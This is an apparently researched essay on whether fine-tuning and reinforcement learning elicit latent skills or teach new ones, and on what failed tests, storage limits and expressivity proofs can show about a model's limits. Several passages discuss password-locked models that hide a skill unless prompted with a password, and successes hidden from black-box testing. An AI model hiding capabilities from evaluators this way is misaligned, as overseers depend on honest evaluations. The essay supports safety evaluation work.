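Suppose a model fails every problem on a test, then solves 60% of similar problems after fine-tuning. The training may have brought out a latent capability or taught the model something new. Researchers who train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password know that the skill was there before fine-tuning, but with an ordinary model they have to judge from the fine-tuning itself.

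A developer about to publish a model's parameters would like to know whether each dangerous skill her testers failed to find is latent in the model or absent from it. Attackers may be able to bring out a latent skill with little effort, but to teach the model a new one they would first have to obtain information it lacks, such as a large set of expert solutions.

### Counting the bits that a model absorbs

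In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Elizabeth Donoway and three colleagues measure how much a model gets from its training data. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), starts from the model's loss on each label, meaning the correct answer to a training question. If the model gave the label probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.1 bit when p is 93%.

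To see why losses measure information, suppose Alice has a set of questions with their labels, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of the model and agree on how to train it. For each question, Alice sends Bob just enough bits to work out the label from the model's prediction, and then both train their copies on that label. As the model improves, she has to send less. After n labels she has sent

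ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

bits, where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on label i just before it trains on that label.

Even after training, the model can't predict new labels perfectly. If its average loss on new labels is L, then n labels contain about nL bits that it still couldn't have predicted. Subtracting those leaves the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

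For example, suppose our mathematician trains a model on 100 yes-or-no labels that say whether a proof is valid. The model starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends with a loss of 0.1 bit. In one case, it needs only two labels to work out what she wants. Its loss is 1 bit on each of those two and 0.1 on each of the other 98, which adds up to 11.8 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 100 labels, 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, gives an EDL of 1.8 bits. In another case, the loss falls evenly from 1 to 0.1 over the whole set. The total is then about 55 bits, and the EDL is about 45. Testing the model before and after training would not distinguish the two cases, because it starts and finishes at the same level in both, but it absorbed about 25 times as much information in the second.

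She can also check how EDL per label changes with the amount of data. The quick learner would already have absorbed its 1.8 bits after ten labels, so its EDL per label falls from 0.18 at ten labels to 0.018 at a hundred. The steady learner would have absorbed only about half a bit after ten labels, so its EDL per label rises from 0.05 to 0.45 over the same range. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. They expect the rise when a task has many separate parts, because the model can't do much with the early examples until it has seen most of the parts. In their simplified model, EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of parts.

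One or two examples could be enough if they only have to show the model which kind of reply to give. A model that can already add might reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If eight kinds of reply are equally likely, a single example that shows which one is wanted supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

### How EDL can mislead

A low EDL suggests elicitation only if the model improved. If the labels were random, each would take about 1 bit to encode and the final loss would also be about 1 bit, so the EDL would be close to zero even if the model had memorised the entire set.

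The measure also counts learning that has little to do with the capability. A model may absorb several bits just from learning to begin with "The answer is", so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Rare skills, on the other hand, barely affect the measure on a broad dataset. A rule that saves 1 bit but applies to one question in a hundred adds only about 0.01 bit per question to the expected improvement, so an evaluator worried about one dangerous skill should measure it separately. The result also depends on the training method, and the theory so far covers only fine-tuning on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning.

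A deeper difficulty is that EDL measures how quickly a model learns, and a model might learn something new very quickly. If it learned an unfamiliar rule from two labels, its EDL would be as low as if it had already known the rule. This matters to someone who wants to know what the original model contained, but much less to a developer worried about misuse, since two labels would be enough for an attacker in either case.

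### How little training can be enough

Several experiments suggest that fine-tuning often adds very little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

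A hundred parameters cannot hold much information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to memorise random sequences stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 400 bits, roughly the content of 50 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model mathematics, so most of what the training brought out must already have been in the other parameters. Some of it may have been fairly trivial, though, such as putting answers in the right form, which pretrained models often lose marks for failing to do.

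*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, used EDL to compare elicitation with teaching. It reports that a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large share of a model's best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that gives the best evidence that prior knowledge causes this difference. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, training that had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters.

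Whether a capability counts as latent also depends on the model's size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The version with 32 billion parameters became much better at reasoning, but those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved slightly or got worse. Larger models' extra room to store new information doesn't explain the result, because the 32-billion version also improved substantially when the researchers trained only a tiny add-on. They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. The larger model might instead just learn faster, an ambiguity that EDL shares.

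The smaller models got better at predicting the text of worked solutions they hadn't trained on. An EDL calculation would probably have counted this improvement as useful information absorbed, even though the models couldn't use it to solve problems. The number of bits a model absorbs is therefore an imperfect guide to its capability.

Sometimes a model can get the gain without being trained. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed the Master Key Hypothesis, compared the hidden states of a small Qwen3 model before and after its developer's later training. They took the average difference, translated it to fit a larger Qwen3 model that hadn't had the later training, and added it to that model's hidden states while it ran. The larger model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% achieved by the developer's full training. The researchers used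 separate questions to tune the strength of the intervention, which added some outside information, but the intervention seems far too simple to have taught the model mathematics.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers now do much of a model's training with reinforcement learning, using a program to check its final answers. This has greatly raised scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the trained models have gained new abilities or have become more reliable at what they could already do occasionally.

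In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether training creates new abilities. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training does create new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the base model when both get hundreds of attempts at each one.

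The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them once each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual problems. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts steadily fell.

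A made-up case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each, while the trained model can solve only one.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In programming, a model is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. So the base models really could solve most of these problems. The researchers' stronger claim, that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models, has less support. It rests partly on an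 analysis of two problems, which measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model.

Later work has repeated the main finding, though not always convincingly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that, on 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, the untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The two pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may amount to one problem.

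If training mainly makes a model's likely answers more likely, similar results should be possible without it. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Karan and Du did this in 2025 with a sampling method that gives extra weight to answers that are already likely under the base model. They reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems.

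### Replies from the other side

One reply is that the narrowing comes from the order of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern that Yue and colleagues describe in models that went through ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. But when reinforcement learning was applied directly to models that hadn't finished pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. This shows that narrowing isn't inevitable, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Yue and colleagues also trained base models directly in their mathematics experiments, and the trained models still fell behind. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few for the base model to overtake the trained one.

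Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to level off, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper interprets this as a modest gain in reasoning, but higher accuracy on single attempts could also come from greater reliability. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. Their experiments used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the far larger runs behind frontier models.

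As with the password-locked mathematics models, reinforcement learning can do little if a model almost never succeeds. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by first fine-tuning some models so that they occasionally produced the correct derivation for a problem. With reinforcement learning, those models reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. One proposed solution is a curriculum, in which the model trains on easier problems before harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this can take a model beyond what its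 base model can do.

### What a model can reach with a given effort

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define elicitation as training that makes behaviour more likely when the model could already produce it with a practical amount of effort, and creation as training that brings new behaviour within reach. They argue that the dispute should be about this distinction, but is partly about the training method instead. Researchers often describe fine-tuning on examples as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery, though either method can do either.

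Their argument uses a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model gives an answer y with probability p₀(y), and the answer earns a reward R(y), the ideal trained model gives it with probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1, a failed one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct proof by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A theorem that the base model proves once in a thousand attempts becomes one that it proves 96% of the time. If it started at one in a billion, it ends at about one in 45,000, which is still useless. This is why an enormous jump in a score can be pure elicitation.

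The formula explains less than it seems to. Some training methods drop the penalty. Yue and colleagues did so when they compared algorithms, and they still saw narrowing. The formula also treats each problem separately, while real training changes parameters that all problems share. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a small artificial world in which a model had to learn to change course after a failure. Success under any one rule strengthened the same general habit. Practice on some theorems might therefore enable a model to prove one it has never proved before.

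Li and Liu also consider behaviour that a model could reach in stages but not in one go. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would need about ten billion attempts to produce the whole proof at once. If a checker can verify each step separately, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in total. Li and Liu say this goes beyond ordinary elicitation because it changes how the model finds the answer. One could also say that the model had the capability all along, because it could do every step.

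*Primitives and Paths* (2026) separately measures whether a model can do the individual steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In its artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that sometimes produced a complete solution, no matter how well they had mastered the steps. But after the researchers trained models on examples of how to combine steps, reinforcement learning led to large gains.

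This also explains why one model in Yue and colleagues' study did go beyond its base. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a large set of DeepSeek R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The model was trained to imitate these solutions, but they contained reasoning that it had rarely or never produced by itself. Training on only 29 examples of the same kind did little for a similar model, as one would expect if the model had to be taught this reasoning.

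On this account, whether training created a capability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts nothing would count as new. Yue and colleagues accept this, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cautions that a trained model that stays ahead at large k hasn't necessarily found strategies its base lacked, though pass@k is still the clearest practical measure.

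### Forecasting the result of training

A developer can't use EDL to find out what training will do before anyone runs it, because calculating EDL requires a training run and the model it produces. She could run a small trial and extrapolate, but Donoway and colleagues list as an open question whether EDL can predict the highest level a model will reach.

A tester can count how often the base model succeeds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with a higher pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that pretraining loss can be a misleading guide, because it can keep improving while the model becomes less likely to produce a good answer within a given number of attempts.

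Forecasts for individual problems are much weaker. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems a model would get better at after a training run. The best signal from the base model had a correlation of 0.36 with the actual gains for one model and 0.17 for another. Gains from a different training run on the same base model predicted them better, with correlations of about 0.51 and 0.34, but a developer doesn't have that data before the first run.

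*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* comes closest to a real forecast. It estimates in advance how many groups of attempts will contain a success that uses the new behaviour. If the number is high enough, the model learns the behaviour; near the threshold, the result depends on luck. A single formula predicted results for training settings between those already tested, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, the kinds of change a developer most needs to forecast.

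A short test can also miss successes that training would find. Suppose our mathematician's model proves a certain theorem once in a thousand attempts on average. She has a 37% chance of seeing no success in a thousand attempts, and that result wouldn't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in ten million. At the initial rate of one in a thousand, a training run with 50,000 groups of eight attempts at the theorem would produce about 400 groups with a success, which may be plenty to learn from. At one in ten million, the expected number would be 0.04.

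Even a good count would forecast the results of only one kind of training. She might use it to predict that reinforcement learning will fail on a theorem, but training on a few expert proofs could change that, as the examples of combined steps did in *Primitives and Paths*. These methods can sometimes predict what a particular training recipe will achieve, but none predicts everything a model could learn.

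An experiment could settle much of the dispute, at least for one training recipe. Researchers would take a model near the frontier and theorems stated after its training data ended, and check every proof so that guessing wouldn't work. They would give the base model as many attempts at each theorem as the entire training run will make in total, and keep only the theorems it never proves. They would then publish a forecast of which of these the trained model will prove, and train the model with a long run of reinforcement learning on other theorems, without human proofs or help from a stronger model.

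If the trained model proved many of the remaining theorems within a few attempts, reinforcement learning would have created a capability by any practical standard. If it proved almost none but improved on theorems its base could sometimes prove, the conclusion of Yue and colleagues would hold well beyond the small models they tested. If the forecast beat a simple guess based on how hard each theorem is for other models, developers would have some reason to trust such forecasts before training a model, as well as explanations afterwards.

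## What can be proved about a model's limits

A developer might want stronger evidence than a forecast before she relies on a claim about what a model can't do. Some limits can be proved mathematically, but most of these proofs support a much narrower claim than "this model can't do it".

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose our mathematician has a large bank of theorems. She draws 300 at random and gives the model one attempt at each, and the checker rejects every proof. Let p be the probability that the model proves a randomly drawn theorem. If the trials are independent, the probability of 300 failures is

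(1 − p)^300.

She wants to know how large p could be before this result would be surprising. If she counts anything with a chance below 5% as surprising, she solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So she can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, she would see 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. She would need about three million trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

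The calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works, but it applies only to theorems drawn from that bank, with that prompt and harness. If she adds a sentence to the prompt, p may change, and the 300 failures can't be used to estimate its new value.

Even in the same set-up, the bound is weaker than it sounds. Her result is compatible with a success rate of 0.9%, which could mean that the model always proves 0.9% of the theorems and never proves the rest, or that it proves each theorem 0.9% of the time. In the second case, a user who made 300 attempts at one theorem would have a 93% chance of getting a proof. To show that this chance is below 5% for a particular theorem, she would have to see about 18,000 attempts at it all fail, which is 60 times as many as the user would make.

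### Average performance across many kinds of task

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study mathematically when a limited number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They treat a task as a distribution of questions together with a judge that scores the answers. A capability is then any summary of the model's behaviour that depends only on how its scores are distributed on each task in the family, such as its average score on each task, or the lowest of those averages. A benchmark score is only evidence about a capability in this sense, because the benchmark contains just a few of the questions the capability covers.

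Suppose a thousand companies use the model, each with its own mix of theorems, and our mathematician wants to estimate the model's average success rate for each company. If the mixes have nothing in common, she can't do much better than test the model separately for each one. But if they overlap, she can use some of the same results for more than one company. For example, suppose each company's mix is a different half of the same bank. If she draws 2,000 theorems from the whole bank, about 1,000 will fall in any given company's half, so she can use the same 2,000 results to estimate every company's rate.

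The general result uses a quantity V, the χ²-radius, which measures how far the mixes differ from the best single pool of questions. To estimate m averages to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all the estimates are that accurate, the evaluator needs a number of tests at most proportional to

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε².

In the example, V is at most 1 regardless of the number of companies. That number appears only inside a logarithm, so if δ is 0.05, increasing the number of companies from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests.

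This lets an evaluator put an upper limit on average performance in many settings at once, again without assuming anything about the model. She needs to know each mix in advance, and the benefit of sharing tests depends heavily on how much the mixes overlap. If each of a million users cares about a different theorem in a bank of a million, V is 999,999, and she gains essentially nothing by sharing tests. People searching for a dangerous capability are in a similar position, since they want the one prompt that works and don't care how the model does on average.

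### Correctness on every case

A good average isn't enough to show that a model adds correctly every time. Wu and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the model, an evaluator would need an impractical number of tests to support such a claim. They consider a program that reads an input of n bits and outputs 0 or 1, where 1 marks an error. The evaluator wants to estimate how many of the 2^n possible inputs lead to errors, and her estimate may be off by at most M. No method of testing can guarantee even a two-thirds chance of success if the number of tests T satisfies

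T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^n / 4.

The proof compares a program that never makes an error with one that makes errors on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random location. Unless the evaluator tests an input in the block, she gets identical results from both programs, and whatever number of errors she reports will be off by more than M for one of them. Choosing her tests cleverly doesn't help much, because each correct answer rules out only a few locations for the block. She also can't dismiss the faulty program as too complicated to be realistic, since it only has to compare its input with the two ends of the block.

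With 40-bit inputs there are about 1.1 trillion cases. If 1,000 of them are exceptional, a random test has about a one in 1.1 billion chance of finding one, so the evaluator needs about a billion tests to expect to find one, and about 3.3 billion for a 95% chance. By the formula with M = 500, even the best method is unreliable with up to about 275 million tests. Forty bits is only five characters of plain text. With ten characters and the same 1,000 exceptions, she would need about 10^21 random tests to expect to find one.

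This is compatible with the calculation for 300 trials. If she tested 300 random inputs and found no errors, she could conclude that the error rate was below about 1%, but there could still be almost 11 billion errors.

An evaluator who knows more about the program can do much better. Suppose she knows that the program checks whether the number of ones among certain input bits is even or odd, but not which bits it uses. A program that uses the wrong bits gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the mistake only about once in a million. Wu and colleagues proved their negative result for simple logical circuits. They expect, but have not proved, similar results for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

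### From hidden errors to hidden successes

Wu and colleagues show how hard it is to certify that a model makes no errors. To claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator must certify that it has no successes. Their proof extends easily to this case, though they don't make the extension themselves, because 0 and 1 are only labels in it. If 1 marks a success, one program in the proof never succeeds and the other succeeds on 1,001 inputs out of 1.1 trillion. An evaluator with 275 million tests can't reliably tell them apart. Password-locked models show that a language model's successes can also be hidden in this way.

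The inference makes Barnett and Thiergart's informal argument against upper bounds more precise, but it depends on conditions that real evaluators can often avoid. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees only the score for each test and can't inspect the program. Our mathematician, however, can read the rejected proofs, and if one fails only in its last line, she knows where to look next.

Successes are also harder to produce than errors. Almost any program can be wrong on a thousand inputs, but a model can prove a hard theorem in response to a thousand odd prompts only if it contains whatever the proof requires. If the model is small and its training data included no mathematics, a hidden ability to prove hard theorems is much less plausible than a hidden error in arithmetic. The proof that black-box testing alone can't rule out such an ability doesn't estimate how likely the ability is.

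An attacker faces the same search as the evaluator. If 1,000 of 1.1 trillion prompts succeed and nothing indicates where they are, an attacker who makes a million attempts has less than one chance in a thousand of finding one. The evaluator has more reason to worry about someone with a clue she lacks, such as the password, or about a very large number of users, any of whom might find a prompt by luck and publish it.

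Wu and colleagues also assume that the model stays fixed, so their results don't cover learning. An evaluator can't test every version that training could produce, because there are more than 10^241 ways to choose 100 training examples from a collection of 10,000. If she fine-tuned 300 copies of the model on randomly chosen sets and none gained a given capability, she could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such sets would produce it. But that bound doesn't apply to people who want the capability, because they won't choose their examples at random.

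### How much a model can store

Some limits follow from a model's size and design, so evaluators can know them without running tests. These limits hold for every possible setting of the parameters, and therefore for every version of the model that fine-tuning could produce, as long as nobody enlarges the model or changes its design.

One such limit is how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on random sequences of tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no general rule could predict. To measure how much a model had memorised, they calculated how many bits its predictions saved in encoding the sequences. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter,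 in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

The figure varies with the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when models had to memorise random labels.

Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to use the parameters. The proven upper limit is the number of bits in the parameters themselves, which was 16 per parameter in most of their experiments. Doubling this to 32 raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

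Even this generous ceiling rules out some abilities. Morris and colleagues mention a model whose 8 billion parameters take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. Compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would still take up 700 gigabytes, so the model can't reproduce all of it from its parameters, however it is fine-tuned.

The ceiling also strengthens the argument that fine-tuning 100 parameters can't teach a model mathematics. That argument relied on the storage estimate in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, which describes its figures for pretrained models as lower bounds, partly because the training runs were short. But even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters would hold only 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text.

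To turn a storage limit into a list of learnable skills, a researcher would need to know how many bits each skill takes up. A skill can take up far fewer bits than the number of cases it covers suggests. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10^20 entries, far more than any current model could store, but the procedure for adding them is short. The length of the shortest possible description of something is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can compute it in general. Researchers can show that a skill fits into a given number of bits by finding a description that short. If they don't find one, it may still exist, just as a prompt that works may exist even though an evaluator hasn't found it.

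A model also keeps learning after its storage is full. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each passage and learned more of the patterns the passages shared. Facts that don't fit in the parameters may not matter much if the model can look them up.

### How much a model can compute without intermediate steps

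A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. If the model has to answer immediately, it has the same number of layers whether the input is ten tokens long or ten thousand. This is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as working out where each of five cups ends up after a long series of swaps.

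*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components, each of which performs a basic logical operation or takes a majority vote. If standard conjectures are correct, TC⁰ excludes many step-by-step tasks, such as checking whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way roads. In that case, no choice of parameters would let a transformer solve these tasks perfectly at every input length without intermediate steps.

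The conjectures are widely believed but unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is in that class if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Models can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can use the text as working memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T intermediate steps, a transformer can express any function that a circuit with T components computes. The table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal and the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. A Turing machine is the standard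 mathematical model of a computer.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
| A fixed power of n, such as n³ | With a high enough power, any problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, and nothing else |
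| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

Mathematicians have proved that some problems take more than n² steps, so the n² limit doesn't rest on a conjecture. But any computer limited to that many steps would face a similar limit. The results concern idealised transformers, and some of the positive results require small changes to the usual design.

Limits are more useful than positive results for supporting claims about what a model could learn. If no setting of the parameters solves a problem, no training will help, but training may still never find a setting that works even if one exists. A developer could use the limit on immediate answers to argue that a model can't carry out very long step-by-step computations unless it writes something down.

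Still, she couldn't say how many swaps it would take for a model to fail. The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, and a large model might track the cups correctly through several hundred swaps first. A model could also be right most of the time without contradicting the proofs. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

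### What the right prompt can do in principle

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a single transformer of fixed size and prove that it can compute any computable function if it receives a suitable prompt and can take unlimited intermediate steps.

The prompt contains a program in a very simple language. Its instructions move along two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, stop, or jump to another instruction depending on what is on a tape. The transformer carries out the program one instruction at a time and writes down each step. It has no separate memory for the tapes, so it works out their contents from this record. A program that takes t steps on a Turing machine takes the transformer at most about t log t tokens.

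Taken literally, this removes any limit on in-context learning, at least for that transformer, because for every task a computer can do, some prompt will get the transformer to do it. But Qiu and colleagues set its parameters by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. They didn't show that a model trained on ordinary text could execute such programs. A trained model would probably make occasional mistakes, which add up over a long program. If it gets each step right 99.99% of the time, it will complete 100,000 steps without an error about once in 22,000 attempts.

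A more basic problem is that the prompt may supply the whole skill. Our mathematician could write a short program that lists every string in her proof language, starting with the shortest, and checks whether each one proves the theorem. Given this program as a prompt, the transformer would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof. If the language has 50 characters and a theorem's shortest proof is 1,000 characters long, the transformer might have to check about 10^1699 strings to find it.

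This transformer can therefore learn, in principle, to prove any provable theorem. The same is true of a laptop with enough memory. The claim doesn't distinguish one model from another, and a developer can't use it to decide whether a model is safe to release. A useful claim has to limit the length of the prompt, the knowledge of its writer and the number of tokens the model may produce, and it has to state how often the model must succeed.

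Once the claim includes such limits, the answer can be no. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 3 billion in a year. Even if it needed only one token per string, it couldn't check every six-character string in that time. This rules out exhaustive search, but not a prompt that gives the model a better method. To rule out every prompt of a given length, a tester would again have to search an enormous space or know something about how the model works.

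### A learning problem that the axioms leave open

*Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that learning is possible. The example is showing advertisements to a website's most frequent visitors without knowing in advance who will visit. In the idealised version, the visitors are points on the line from 0 to 1. The learner sees a finite sample from an unknown distribution and has to choose a finite set of points whose probability is close to the highest possible. According to *Learnability*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, whether this is possible depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the points on the line, which the standard axioms don't settle.

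The result doesn't carry over to actual language models. It requires an infinite set of possible cases, but a real model can receive only finitely many prompts because it has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. The result also counts any mathematical function as a learner, even one that no algorithm could compute. Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that Ben-David and colleagues raise this as a problem with the usual definition of learnability. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019), the mathematician K. P. Hart suggests that even the abstract problem may be "not so undecidable after all".

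However, anyone with enough computing power can carry out a particular training run on a particular model and see whether the model then passes a finite test.

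## How confident claims about a model's limits should be

Few claims about a model's limits come with a mathematical proof. Most are based on failed attempts to get a model to do a task. Such a claim deserves less confidence the further it goes beyond what was tested.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

The table runs from the easiest claim to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could overturn it |
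|---|---|---|
| The model did X | A record of one success, checked for shortcuts | Signs that the model cheated or the grader made a mistake |
| The model failed at X in this set-up | A record of the attempts and the set-up | A grading mistake |
| Nobody with a given budget can now get X from the model | A search at least as good as those people could make, and reason to think it would have found X | A better prompt, harness or training set within the budget |
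| The model could never learn X | A proof that covers every way of training and equipping it | A way around the proof's assumptions |

The top two claims describe past events, so a good record is almost enough to establish them, and they don't go out of date. For example, it is still true that GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer-overflow tests with Meta's original prompt. Anyone who concluded from this that people couldn't get the model to exploit such flaws was making the third claim, and was wrong. A tester can also estimate how future attempts in the same set-up will go, as when 300 failed proofs put a model's success rate below about 1%.

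The third claim can be weak or strong. A modest search is enough to support "No student with a laptop can get this model to do X this month," but to support "No government can do it by 2030," the evaluator has to anticipate methods that nobody has invented. Hardly anyone has evidence for the fourth claim. Even a proven storage limit only rules out the model reciting more text from memory than it can store, and it could still be able to look the text up.

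### How much a failed search should change a belief

Suppose our mathematician thinks there is a 50% chance that someone with her budget could get a model to prove a certain class of theorems. She hires testers, and they fail. How much she should lower her estimate depends on their detection rate, which is the probability that they would find the capability if the model had it.

Suppose 50 of 100 models like this one have the capability. If the detection rate is 80%, the testers find it in 40 models and miss it in 10. They also don't find it in the 50 models that lack it, so 10 of the 60 models with negative results have the capability. A negative result should therefore lower the estimated chance that this model has it from 50% to 17%. If the detection rate is only 30%, the testers miss 35 capable models. Then 35 of the 85 models with negative results have the capability, and the estimate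 should fall only to 41%.

Her starting estimate matters too:

| Estimate before the search | After failure, with 80% detection | After failure, with 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 17% | 41% |
| 90% | 64% | 86% |

Two people can agree that a model failed a test, and on the test's detection rate, but still reasonably disagree about the model's limits if they started with different estimates. Those estimates might come from how similar models did, how the model does on related tasks, or how fast models have been improving.

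If X is dangerous, even 17% may be too high. To lower her estimate from 50% to below 5% after one failed search, she would need a detection rate of about 95%. If she started at 20%, a detection rate of about 79% would be enough.

### Why the detection rate is uncertain

She could estimate the detection rate by giving her testers models with planted skills. If they found the skill in eight models out of ten, her best estimate would be 80%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If she started out thinking there was a 50% chance that a model had the skill, her estimate after a failed search could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 36%. Testing more models would narrow the range but wouldn't show whether planted skills are easier to find than accidentally latent ones, and the measured recovery rates don't settle that either.

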